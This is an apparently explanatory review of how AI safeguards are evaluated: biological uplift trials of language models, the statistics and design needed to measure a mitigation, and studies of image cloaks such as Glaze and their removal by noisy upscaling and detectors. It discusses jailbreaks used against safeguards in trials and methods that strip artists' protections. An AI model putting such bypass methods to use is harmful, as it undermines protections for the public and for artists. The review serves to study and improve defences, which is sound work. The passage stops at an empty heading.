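The two rows on growing cells mostly describe the same people. The second excludes 25 who stopped early or missed too many sessions, and excluding them moves the result from just outside the 5% significance threshold to inside it. Removing people after random assignment can bias a comparison, because those removed from one group may differ from those removed from the other. Serious bias seems unlikely here, since the groups lost 12 and 13 people, and only two of those removed from each group had succeeded at the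 task.

The P-values are a bigger reason for caution. They are one-sided and count only evidence that AI helped. A two-sided test would double the 0.025 to about 0.05. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. Even if AI helped with none of them, the chance of getting at least one P-value below 0.05 would be up to about 19%. AI probably helped people grow cells, but this trial alone doesn't establish that.

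Hong and colleagues calculated the average gain because so few people had finished the harder tasks. They used a statistical model to combine the results from all five tasks and estimate how much AI would help with another task of the same kind. The estimated probability of some improvement was about 86%, and gains above 2.6-fold were unlikely, which is the same upper limit as for the main outcome. This is the trial's most informative estimate, but it depends on assumptions that the researchers chose after seeing the results.

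The AI group's lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it appears because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a few people who get started early can put their group ahead on many steps. Hong and colleagues had also registered one partial outcome, or milestone, for each task. The AI group led on three of the four later milestones, and the two groups were about level on virus production, at 13.0% and 13.2%. None of these differences was significant by itself. AI seems to have helped people start and make progress more than it helped them finish.

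Hong and colleagues fixed their outcomes in advance but later made two changes. They changed the statistical test when they saw how few people were succeeding, and after the trial they lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original. They made both changes before they learned who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen them to favour either result.

### How many people a trial needs

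A trial can easily miss a real effect when success is rare. Suppose that 5% of people succeed with the internet alone and that AI doubles this to 10%. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect, which statisticians call the trial's power. For 5% and 10%, this gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. Hong and colleagues had fewer than a fifth of that.

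The trial's design was reasonable given the success rates people expected. Pilot work suggested rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, for which about 75 people per group would have given 90% power. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

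Researchers can also increase a trial's statistical power by choosing an outcome that more people reach, such as growing cells, or one that gives credit for partial progress. But these outcomes are less closely tied to the harm the safeguard is meant to prevent. Keeping cells alive is a routine skill, and a safeguard that stopped novices from learning it would not necessarily stop anyone from making a weapon.

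In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which reports a pilot with ten people, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) argue that an uplift study should describe how AI changes what people do rather than test statistically whether uplift occurred. This makes sense for a pilot, which can reveal where people get stuck. But a developer who wants to claim that a safeguard reduces uplift needs an estimate of its effect, and a trial with ten people is too small to provide a useful one.

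### Written and computer tasks

AI made a much bigger difference in a study done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of difficult biology questions, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use several leading models at once, and the others had only the internet.

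The study was only partly a randomised trial. Ten people without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on the computing tasks, usually one each, and the researchers assigned them at random. Some participants had already tested language models or written prompts for them.

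In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, adjusted accuracy was about 5% for people without AI and just over 17% for people with it, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper reports that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a virology design task in which every participant received the scientific paper that described the method, so the AI could not help by finding it, and the two groups scored about the same.

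Novices with AI outscored experts with internet access on three of the four question sets that both groups answered. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, novices averaged 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts averaged 22.2%. The comparison probably favors the novices, because they had ample time and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The novice results on such questions also come from only ten people.

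The same novices were often wrong even when they said they were completely certain. In those cases, participants with AI averaged about 45% accuracy and those without it averaged about 35%. AI improved their judgement somewhat, but someone following a long procedure could not rely on that judgement.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards barely hindered participants. The paper's summary states that 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information, but the main text states only that they gave "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards". The figure comes mostly from participants' free-text comments, which the researchers classified using AI models and other automated methods. A person who never mentioned a refusal may have met none, or may have met one and not thought it worth recording. The tasks were also test questions, some of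 which a well-designed safeguard might reasonably allow. The figure is therefore good evidence that safeguards seldom obstructed this work, but weaker evidence that they would fail against someone openly planning an attack.

### Why the two trials differ

The two trials used similar models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the choice of models can't explain much of the difference between their results. The choice of measures explains a little. Converting Zhang and colleagues' odds ratio into a ratio of success rates, with a baseline success rate of 5%, gives an interval of about 2.4 to 5.3, which barely overlaps the laboratory trial's 0.74 to 2.62.

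Most of the gap probably comes from differences between the tasks. Participants in a written test can hand in whatever the model produces, and Zhang and colleagues found signs that many answers contained model-written text. In a laboratory, participants still have to handle the cells without contaminating them and tell by eye whether they are healthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

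Physical skill can't be the whole explanation, however. Assembling DNA began with choosing the right fragments and supplies on paper, and the models often got this wrong. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate as the internet group. They may also have used the AI poorly. Around 40% never uploaded a picture, and those who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

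The written tasks also give a study more statistical power because each participant can answer many questions. In the laboratory, eight weeks of work by one person produced only one success or failure on the main outcome.

Both results can therefore be right. In mid-2025, AI gave novices a lot of knowledge but much less practical ability. Hong and colleagues caution that their trial does not estimate the worst case. It left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and including those steps would have made success harder, but newer models and better tools could make it easier. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the small effect in the laboratory is weak evidence that AI adds little today.

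### Planning studies and expert trials

Earlier trials asked people to plan an attack on paper and had experts grade the plans. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, gave 15 teams either internet access alone or internet access plus a language model from the summer of 2023. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that the plans made with AI scored 0.94 times as high as the others, which was not a significant difference (P = 0.64). The same year, OpenAI ran a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Participants with GPT-4 scored about 1.15 times as high as those without it, but this difference was not significant either. Both studies had too few teams or people in each condition to detect a modest effect, so the early reports of "no significant uplift" were weak reassurance.

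Anthropic then began to find larger effects. In its trial of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, the company gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had eight to ten people, and the AI group used Claude "with safeguards removed". The AI group's plans scored about 2.5 times as high as those of the internet group.

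Groups this small give unstable results. Vaccaro and colleagues' review reports a ratio of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, in one of Anthropic's planning trials and 1.5 in the next, and only the first was significant. The model had not become less capable between the trials, but different participants, or changes in the task or its grading, could easily explain the difference.

The newest trials in system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, involve experts. *Section 2*, a page of notes on the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the results of a virology trial with PhD-level biologists. Participants with only the internet earned an average of 27% of the marks, and those with an agentic version of the model, which can work through many steps by itself, earned 68%. Plans written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared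 with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. One critical failure may ruin a plan, so a score of 68% does not mean that two thirds of the plans would work.

A much larger planning study from Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), tested an unreleased model with 527 non-experts, divided among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) scenarios. Some planned with AI from the start, some planned without it, and others planned without it on the first day, then used it to revise their plans on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

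Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, was at least 10% of the scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological scenario met this standard. Yet the experts rated 69% of the chemical material produced with AI as at least equal to expert instruction. A grader who looked only at the answers would have called the model dangerous in chemistry, although it did not make people's chemical plans materially better than those they could produce with the internet.

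The revision test probably exaggerates uplift because no group revised without AI. People who revised their plans had four more hours to work on them, so some of their improvement may have come from the extra time.

### From measuring a model to measuring a mitigation

None of these results shows how well a safeguard works. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, so their trial compares the internet with AI that lacks one of its main protections. The classifiers therefore can't explain why the success rates were similar. A much higher success rate in the AI group would have shown that the model was useful, not that the classifiers had failed. The models presumably kept their refusal training, so the trial does not measure a completely unprotected model either.

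Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, gave participants models with safeguards but had no group using the same models without them. Subtracting one study's result from the other's would be meaningless because the people and tasks were so different.

Anthropic's trials were meant to help decide whether a model needed stricter safeguards. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described them as measuring what a model could do for a novice without the company's protections. Anthropic says it activated stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. That is a sensible use of an uplift trial, but it doesn't show whether the chosen safeguards work.

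To measure a mitigation's effect, researchers need three randomly assigned groups: one with the internet alone, one with the internet and the safeguarded AI, and one with the internet and the same AI without safeguards. Their success rates might be 10%, 14% and 30%, respectively.

| Comparison | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafeguarded AI minus internet | Uplift from the model | 20 points |
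| Safeguarded AI minus internet | Uplift that remains | 4 points |
| Unsafeguarded AI minus safeguarded AI | Effect of the mitigation | 16 points, or 80% of the uplift |

If the unsafeguarded AI gives no uplift, the mitigation has nothing to remove, and the trial can't show whether it would work on a stronger model. If the uplift is small, the trial needs so many participants that it becomes very expensive. Suppose 5% of participants succeed with the internet and 10% with the unsafeguarded AI, and the safeguard removes half the gain. The researchers must then distinguish 7.5% from 10%, which by the earlier formula takes about 2,000 people per group, or 6,000 across the three groups. Graded scores or easier tasks would reduce the number, but the trial would then measure something further from the actual harm.

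Using harmless tasks creates another problem, because a good filter should let harmless requests through. A trial that asked people to grow ordinary cells might therefore find no difference between the safeguarded and the unsafeguarded AI, even if the filter would block every request about a dangerous virus. Researchers could train the filter to treat the harmless task as forbidden, much as Nikolić and colleagues taught a model to refuse maths, but the trial would then test the type of safeguard rather than the exact one the public uses. They could instead use dangerous topics and stop at written plans, but then they wouldn't learn whether the plans work.

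Participants must also have a realistic chance to get around the safeguard. If the researchers tell participants to give up after a refusal, the safeguard will look better than it is. If the researchers supply a working jailbreak, the trial measures what the safeguard still achieves after someone has found and shared a bypass. Either condition can be useful, provided the threat model specifies which one applies.

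#### Has anyone run it?

Anthropic seems to have run a small trial of this kind in 2024. A review by Gupta and colleagues lists a trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts in three groups, using both the safety-trained model and a "helpful-only" version trained without refusals. The trial found no significant uplift, but with ten people per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 1.25 standard deviations, which is very large. The trial also predates Anthropic's current filters.

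A second trial from Anthropic came close to the design in a different way, by using a recently discovered jailbreak. Preliminary results appear in an appendix to the company's 2025 report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Vaccaro and colleagues list the trial in that report as having 24 participants, eight in each of three conditions, and no significant result. Testing a jailbroken model with people is valuable because it could show how much help remains despite both the safeguard and the damage the jailbreak does to the answers, but eight people per group are far too few to measure this.

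Amazon's study is the largest to test a model before and after mitigation. After the study found radiological uplift, the company trained the model on adversarial examples and updated its content filter. Gupta and colleagues report that the mitigated model no longer exceeded their thresholds in a follow-up test. This is encouraging, but the paper gives no group sizes or scores for the follow-up. Because the thresholds require statistical significance, falling below them doesn't show that uplift fell significantly. A smaller follow-up would be more likely to fall below them even if uplift hadn't changed. Randomly assigning people to the two versions and comparing the results directly would have avoided this problem.

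Therefore, no published trial has run the three-group design with enough people to measure a plausible effect. Claims that a safeguard reduces uplift rest mostly on combining two separate findings, that a model without safeguards helps people and that the safeguarded version usually refuses or gives worse answers.

A complete trial might need a fourth group that uses the best open-weight model, to measure how much help the safeguarded model still adds beyond that of a model anyone can run at home.

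#### Which mistake matters more

Researchers disagree about how strict the statistics should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, a tenth of the usual 0.05, because fragile results can mislead policy. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power and warn that strict corrections for multiple tests can hide real risks, since overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They also object to treating a non-significant result as proof of safety. Researchers should instead run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit set in advance. The main outcome of the laboratory trial would fail such a test for any limit below 2.6-fold.

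In a trial of a mitigation, the more dangerous statistical error depends on what researchers compare the safeguarded AI with. If they compare it with the internet, the more dangerous error is missing uplift that remains, so high statistical power matters most. If they compare it with the unsafeguarded AI, the more dangerous error is crediting the safeguard with an effect it doesn't have, so a strict significance threshold makes more sense. Using one rule for both comparisons would probably make a weak safeguard look better than it is in at least one of them.

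### Novices, experts and teams

Most of these trials recruit novices, and some critics think this is the wrong population. A novice needs a great deal of help to become dangerous, while a trained biologist may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge, and can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Even modest uplift could therefore matter more for the biologist, and trials with novices would not detect it.

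Gupta and colleagues reply that the question in safety frameworks is whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat. They argue that skilled people already have enough knowledge to plan or carry out an attack, so including them would mix existing ability with help from AI. The study also excludes most people with no training, because they could not act on the model's instructions. Participants had not finished a degree in the subject, but all except those in the nuclear scenario had taken at least one relevant course.

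The reply justifies testing novices, but that is no reason to neglect experts. In the Mythos Preview trial, biologists with only the internet earned 27% of the marks and those with AI earned more than twice that, so even skilled people lacked some of the knowledge they needed. Random assignment also deals with the worry about existing ability, because both groups start out about equally able. There are far more novices than experts, so a safeguard against novices may still prevent more attempts than one against experts. But a developer should not present a trial with novices as evidence about trained biologists, who can phrase requests like ordinary researchers and may be much harder for a filter to recognise.

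Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing people alone, the AI alone, and people and the AI as a team, then reporting two ratios. The uplift ratio divides the team's score by the score of people alone. The synergy ratio divides the team's score by the higher of the other two scores, so it exceeds 1 only if the team beats both.

Zhang and colleagues' results show why trials should also test the AI alone. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% alone and 41.3% with AI, an uplift ratio of about 4. The models alone averaged 41.1%, so the novices added almost nothing. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3% and the AI alone scored 49.2%, a synergy ratio of about 0.5. Novices who learned when to rely on the model could have scored nearly twice as high with the same model. A safety argument that depends on novices using AI badly may therefore not hold for long.

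The uplift ratio can mislead when success is rare. An increase from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 gives a ratio of 5, while an increase from 50% to 90% gives only 1.8. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, however, it may mean very little, because it can happen by chance. If the true success rate is 5% in both groups, a control group of ten people will have no successes about 60% of the time, and a single success in the AI group would then make the ratio infinite. Researchers should report the two success rates and their uncertainty with the ratio.

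Vaccaro and colleagues also note that large trials take months, while new models appear constantly. They suggest using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. This could work for judging models if there were enough good trials to fit the relationship. It would be much less useful for judging mitigations, because a filter that blocks only dangerous requests doesn't change a model's scores on ordinary biology and coding tests, so the predicted uplift would be the same with or without the filter.

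## Evaluations of image protection tools

Controlled comparisons are easier to run for image cloaks, the small protective changes that people make to pictures before posting them, than for chatbot safeguards. Researchers can train the same image generator on protected and unprotected copies of the same art, and anyone can look at the results. Yet published findings on Glaze, the best-known cloak, range from over 90% protection to very little. The studies used different training methods and judges, and asked the judges different questions.

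### What cloaks prevent and how they work

Most cloaks for artists are meant to stop style imitation. An imitator fine-tunes an image generator, which means continuing its training on a small set of one artist's pictures, until it can draw any subject in that artist's style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, describe a tool that interferes with this training. It acts on the feature extractor, the part of the generator that converts a picture into numbers. For each picture *x*, the tool works in three steps:

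1. It picks a target style *T* that is clearly different from the artist's own.
2. It makes a copy of the picture in that style, with the same subject and layout. The copy is written Ω(*x*, *T*).
3. It searches for a small change δ that brings the features of the altered picture, Φ(*x* + δ), as close as possible to the features of the copy, Φ(Ω(*x*, *T*)), while keeping the visible change below a limit *p*.

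People see almost the same picture as before, but a generator trained on many such pictures learns a style closer to *T*. Raising the limit improves the protection but makes the picture look worse. More than 92% of the artists surveyed would post a picture cloaked at *p* = 0.05, and about a third would accept *p* = 0.2, where the changes are plainly visible.

Mist, another tool for artists, also acts on the feature extractor. Anti-DreamBooth, designed to prevent fake images of real people, disrupts the part of the generator that produces the picture. PhotoGuard is meant to stop people from using AI to edit somebody else's photo. It tries to suppress all the information that the model extracts from the photo. Shan and colleagues consider this approach too indiscriminate to prevent style imitation.

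### Four measures of success

| Measure | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Image-similarity score | Two pictures, by their pixels or features | Whether a generator can learn the style from the picture |
| Classifier score | The label a program gives a picture with the label it should have | Poor image quality, and differences within a label |
| Artists' ratings | An imitation with the artist's real work | How well the generator would have done without the cloak |
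| Paired comparison | An imitation from protected art with one from unprotected art | Whether either imitation is any good |

Similarity scores are the weakest evidence that someone has removed a cloak. A cloaked picture is supposed to look almost identical to the original, so it would score well even before anyone tried to remove the cloak.

Researchers can easily compute classifier scores for thousands of pictures. Shan and colleagues used a genre classifier, and counted the protection as successful when the artist's real genre was not among its top three predictions for an imitation. But two illustrators in the same genre can have very different styles. The classifier also didn't measure the quality of the imitations. When DALL·E-mega, a weaker generator, imitated current artists from uncloaked pictures, 6.4% of the imitations failed by the classifier's measure, while human artists rated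 31.9% as failures.

A classifier can check whether the face in an edited photo still matches the person. This is a more direct measure than one for style because identity is easier to define, but it doesn't show whether the photo would convince or humiliate anyone.

### The Glaze evaluation

Shan and colleagues relied mainly on artists to judge the protection. They surveyed 1,156 people from the art community, and 151 of them answered a longer follow-up survey. The test pictures imitated 13 artists, four living and nine historical. Raters saw four imitations beside four original works and rated the protection's success on a five-point scale from "not successful at all" to "very successful". The protection rate is the share of raters who chose one of the top two answers.

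| Condition | Protection rate |
|---|---|
| No cloak | 4.6% for living artists, 4.2% for historical |
| Cloak, no countermeasure | 94.3% and 93.3% |
| Commercial imitation service | Above 92.1% |
| Imitator's generator uses a different feature extractor | Above 90.2% |
| Only a quarter of the artist's pictures cloaked | 87.2% |
| Generator trained to resist cloaks | Above 88.7% |
| Noise or compression, then automated repair | Above 85.3% |

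They also tried to detect cloaked pictures as outliers among an artist's work. The detector found less than 53% of the cloaked pictures, and less than 65% of the pictures it flagged were cloaked.

The first two rows are good evidence that the cloak works against an imitator who doesn't try to remove it, at least with the training method tested. The rows on countermeasures are harder to interpret because noise and compression made the imitations worse, and the artists counted poor imitations as successful protection. Some of the 85% may therefore reflect damage from the countermeasure rather than protection from the cloak. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to apply the same processing to unprotected art and have artists rate those imitations too.

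### Comparing imitations with each other

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) used unprotected art as the baseline. They tested Glaze 1.1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth with ten artists, five living and five historical. For each artist, they trained an image generator on 18 pictures and had it draw ten subjects, such as a piano or a castle in the jungle.

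Raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, then saw two imitations of the same subject, one from protected art and one from unprotected art. Five raters judged each pair, choosing the imitation with better quality and, separately, the one closer to the artist's style. The score is the share of votes for the imitation from protected art. A perfect cloak would score close to 0%, while 50% means that raters had no overall preference and the cloak no longer made a difference.

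Hönig and colleagues ran each test without a countermeasure and then with each of four countermeasures. The best single countermeasure was "noisy upscaling", which cleans the pictures with existing image software before training. The "best of four" result uses whichever countermeasure raters liked most for each subject.

| Tool | No countermeasure (quality / style) | Noisy upscaling (quality / style) | Best of four (quality / style) |
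|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | 22.2% / 30.8% | 39.4% / 41.6% | 56.6% / 51.2% |
| Mist | 9.0% / 19.4% | 42.8% / 44.2% | 62.0% / 53.4% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 11.6% / 21.8% | 45.0% / 44.0% | 56.6% / 52.4% |

All three tools gave some protection against a naive imitator. Noisy upscaling removed most of it, though some seems to have survived. Each average in the table rests on 500 votes but only 100 pairs of pictures. If the raters of a pair always agreed, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, so the true rates behind Glaze's scores of around 40% are probably below 50%, but how far below is uncertain.

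The best-of-four scores exaggerate the cloaks' failure. The forger gets four tries and the unprotected imitation only one, and the raters' votes decided which try counted. If raters had voted at random on every pair, and the researchers had picked the winner for each subject by adding up its ten quality and style votes, the winners would still have averaged about 66%. Scores of 51% to 62% therefore don't show that imitations from protected art were as good as the others. Real forgers can also try several methods and keep the best picture, but they can do this whether or not the art is protected.

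#### The gap between the two studies

The change of question explains at most part of the disagreement. A rater should prefer the imitation from protected art only if that imitation succeeded or the one from unprotected art failed. In Shan and colleagues' survey, imitations from protected art succeeded about 6% of the time, and those from unprotected art failed about 4% of the time. Hönig and colleagues point out that Glaze should therefore have scored at most about 10% on their test, but with no countermeasure it scored 22.2% on quality and 30.8% on style.

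Careless raters could account for part of this, because random guesses pull every score towards 50%. In Hönig and colleagues' first pilot, answers were barely better than chance, and they then added training and control questions. But the same raters gave Mist only 9.0% on quality, so at most about 18% of the quality votes can have been guesses. With that many guesses, a true score of 10% would show up as about 17%, still below 22.2%.

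The training method probably matters more. Hönig and colleagues used a standard public fine-tuning program, and Glaze protected much less well against it than against the program its developers had used. The developers' program also produced worse imitations even from unprotected art. An artist can't control which program an imitator uses, so a cloak that depends on the program is fragile even if nobody tries to defeat it.

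### Absolute and relative judgments

Raters can judge whether an imitation is good enough to count (an absolute question) or which of two imitations is better (a relative question). If the generator imitates badly, a useless cloak can look excellent under the absolute question. In the following invented example, each imitation is either good or bad. Raters choose the good one if only one is good, and otherwise toss a coin.

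| Case | Good imitations, unprotected art | Good imitations, cloaked art | Protection rate (absolute) | Paired score (50% = no protection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong generator, useless cloak | 90% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Strong generator, effective cloak | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Weak generator, useless cloak | 20% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Weak generator, perfect cloak | 20% | 0% | 100% | 40% |

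In the third row, the cloak has no effect, but 80% of the imitations fail anyway. Researchers who used only the absolute question would attribute all of those failures to the cloak. The paired score is 50%, which correctly shows no effect.

The real studies contain milder versions of this case. In Shan and colleagues' study, artists rated the protection as successful about 30% of the time when DALL·E-mega imitated uncloaked art, and under 5% of the time with the stronger Stable Diffusion. The study published these baselines, so readers can allow for them. Hönig and colleagues also asked raters how well their generator imitated unprotected art, and only a little over 70% of the answers called the result at least somewhat successful.

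The fourth row shows that the relative question has its own weakness. The cloak has stopped every good imitation, yet it scores 40%, because in most pairs both pictures are bad and raters are guessing. If *u* is the share of good imitations from unprotected art and *c* the share from cloaked art, the paired score in this simple model is

½ + (*c* − *u*) / 2,

so it can't fall below ½ − *u*/2, however well the cloak works. Glaze's average of 40.5% against noisy upscaling would correspond to a drop of 19 percentage points in the share of good imitations. If about 70% were good without a cloak, about 51% would be good with one. Real raters see shades of quality, so this is only a rough conversion, but it suggests that a determined imitator would usually succeed, and that 40% should not be read as "80% of the way to no protection" without knowing how good the generator was.

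Researchers could avoid both problems by mixing imitations from protected and unprotected art, asking raters the absolute question about each one without telling them which kind it is, and reporting the rate for each kind. They would also need to apply any countermeasure to both sets.

### The reply and Glaze 2.1

The Glaze team confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. It objected that the method often damages the pictures, especially faces, textured art and high-contrast work, so an imitator who removes more of the cloak also loses more of the style. Smooth, flat styles such as cartoons are more vulnerable.

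Hönig and colleagues had checked for such damage by putting uncloaked originals through noisy upscaling. Raters preferred the processed version 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% for style, so on average the process did no visible harm. But the check covered only two works from each of six artists, and the textured styles the Glaze team was worried about could have been damaged even if the average was unaffected. The Glaze team's first tests also used its own version of noisy upscaling, and it later acknowledged that Hönig and colleagues' code produced better pictures.

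The team released Glaze 2.1 in response and said it protected better than earlier versions. They supported this with sample pictures but gave no protection rates. Hönig and colleagues' check of version 2.0 had also been informal. They tried imitating one cartoon-style artist and judged the results almost perfect.

Nasyrov, Bach and Laube (2025), in *Evaluating Glaze's Effectiveness*, measured how well version 2.1 works. They fine-tuned generators on the work of four historical artists, then showed the results to 90 people not selected for knowledge of art. Participants studied nine originals by each artist, then chose every generated picture they thought represented the style well.

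| Training pictures | Share of generated pictures selected |
|---|---|
| Unprotected | 57.4% |
| Cloaked with Glaze 2.1 | 26.5% |
| Cloaked, then compressed | 45.5% |
| Cloaked, then reduced in size | 42.8% |
| Cloaked, then blurred and sharpened | 38.2% |

The cloak lowered the selection rate by 30.9 points, and compression reversed 19 points of that drop, or about 61%. Social media sites routinely compress and shrink uploads, so an artist may lose much of the protection without any imitator trying to remove it.

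The exact percentages should be read with some caution. When a generator gave uneven results, which happened more often with cloaked art, Nasyrov and colleagues made up to 25 pictures and kept the best three. A forger would do something similar, but this selection understates how often the cloak spoiled a picture. They also didn't test art that was compressed but not cloaked. For Van Gogh, participants selected imitations from cloaked and compressed art more often than imitations from unprotected art (68.5% against 54.4%). Removing a cloak shouldn't make an imitation better than it would have been without one, so something else must have affected that result, perhaps the choice of pictures.

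### Later removal studies

Newer studies have moved from weakening cloaks to detecting and removing them. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a system on examples made with the public protection tools. It detected 99.98% of pictures treated with Nightshade, a related tool that corrupts a generator's training, and wrongly flagged no untreated ones. They also report that it removes the changes effectively and that a single model can recognise changes made by several tools. Shan and colleagues' earlier outlier detector missed almost half of the cloaked pictures, so a copier can now find protected pictures much more reliably. According to the University of Cambridge, Glaze and Nightshade have together been downloaded almost nine million times, and the LightShed researchers wanted to warn artists and encourage better tools.

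A copier may not need a specialised system. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used ordinary image-editing models to weaken six kinds of protection, including cloaks for art and for photos of faces. More capable models generally did better. Against one cloak meant to prevent face manipulation, the best open model restored photos well enough for the face to match the right person in about 78% of cases. When the researchers redesigned that cloak to resist one of these models, it protected only 17% of a small set of pictures, all of which had cloaks the model had previously defeated.

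Their user study is less convincing. It compared LightShed with other removal methods on imitations of cat photos, with 15 participants in one part and six in the other. In over 85% of pairs, raters preferred pictures generated from clean images to pictures generated from images that LightShed had treated. Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed fails to remove Mist's protection. However, raters did not clearly prefer pictures generated from clean images to those generated from images with Mist's cloak still in place. If the cloak had no detectable effect, the pictures generated after treatment may be poor because LightShed damaged the images rather than because the cloak survived.

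The same study shows why a score above 50% needs explaining. When the researchers used a commercial model from OpenAI to remove the cloak, raters judged more than 80% of the time that the results fit the requested subject better than results from images that had never been cloaked. The model presumably also improved the pictures. That helps someone who wants attractive pictures of cats, but the same improvement to an illustrator's brushwork may erase the style a forger wants to copy.

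### Who should judge

Shan and colleagues regard professional artists as the only reliable judges, since style is subjective and artists know it best. But these artists were recruited through networks campaigning on the issue, and 97% of those surveyed expected AI imitation to reduce job security for some artists, so they may have wanted the tool to work. Still, they gave uncloaked art a protection rate below 5%, so they were not simply approving everything.

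Hönig and colleagues also wanted artists as raters, but most of those they approached were reluctant to help expose the limits of existing tools. They argue that ordinary raters are a reasonable choice because such people may be customers, and an imitation that satisfies customers can take work from the artist. Similarly, some artists in the Glaze survey said they could spot differences between imitations and originals on close inspection but doubted that the general public would notice.

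It makes sense to choose judges according to the harm. People who commission illustrations are the right judges of whether an imitation would replace paid work, but none of these studies recruited them specifically. An art director may be nearly as demanding as an artist, while someone who wants a cheap picture for a blog may accept almost anything. The public's judgment matters if the worry is that imitations crowd real work out of search results. If the harm is the use of a person's work without consent, even a poor imitation may be a wrong, so quality ratings can't show whether the cloak has prevented that harm. For a manipulated photo, the most important judges are probably people who know the person in it.

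### Average and worst-case protection

An artist deciding whether to publish needs to know how well a cloak protects their own work, which an average over ten artists doesn't reveal. Against noisy upscaling, Glaze's quality scores ranged from 12% for one living artist to 56% for Alphonse Mucha and Edward Hopper. Each score comes from only ten pairs of pictures, so some of the spread is chance. But chance is unlikely to explain why the living artist had the lowest score in five of the six combinations of tool and question.

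An artist can seem well protected when the generator imitates even their unprotected work poorly. Hönig and colleagues noticed that countermeasures against the protection succeeded least in such cases. The style may be difficult for that generator, and a better one could learn it. Artists can't check this, because the tools don't show how vulnerable a particular style is.

The average is also the wrong summary for an artist with a determined imitator, because the imitator can choose the method that works best on that artist and needs only one good set of results. A worst-case criterion would report the strongest known countermeasure for each artist and judge the tool by its least protected users. The case for this criterion is even stronger for photos, since one convincing sexual image can do lasting harm no matter how many other attempts failed.

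### Published pictures and later attacks

An artist can replace a picture online with a newly cloaked version, but the old copy may remain in an archive or on an imitator's computer, where the artist can't update it as a company can update a chatbot's filter after somebody defeats it. Pleimling and colleagues describe this as having "only one chance" to protect an image. A test on the day of release therefore gives only an upper limit on the protection a picture will have later.

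If there were a 20% chance each year that someone would publish a way to defeat a cloak, a picture would have a 33% chance of still being protected after five years (0.8⁵) and an 11% chance after ten. The 20% is invented, but the actual record is not encouraging. Hönig and colleagues' most successful methods used techniques that already existed when the cloaks came out, so some pictures may never have had the protection their owners expected.

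Shan and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a future countermeasure could expose art cloaked with Glaze today, and they saw the tool as a first step while laws and regulations catch up. Temporary protection can be worthwhile for an artist whose style later changes. More than 81% of the artists they surveyed had changed style during their careers, and half of those were less worried about theft of their older styles. An artist whose style has been stable for decades benefits less from a few years' delay, and an imitator may already have plenty of their uncloaked work. A person's face is unlikely to change so much that an old photo of it no longer needs protection.

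### Raising the copier's cost

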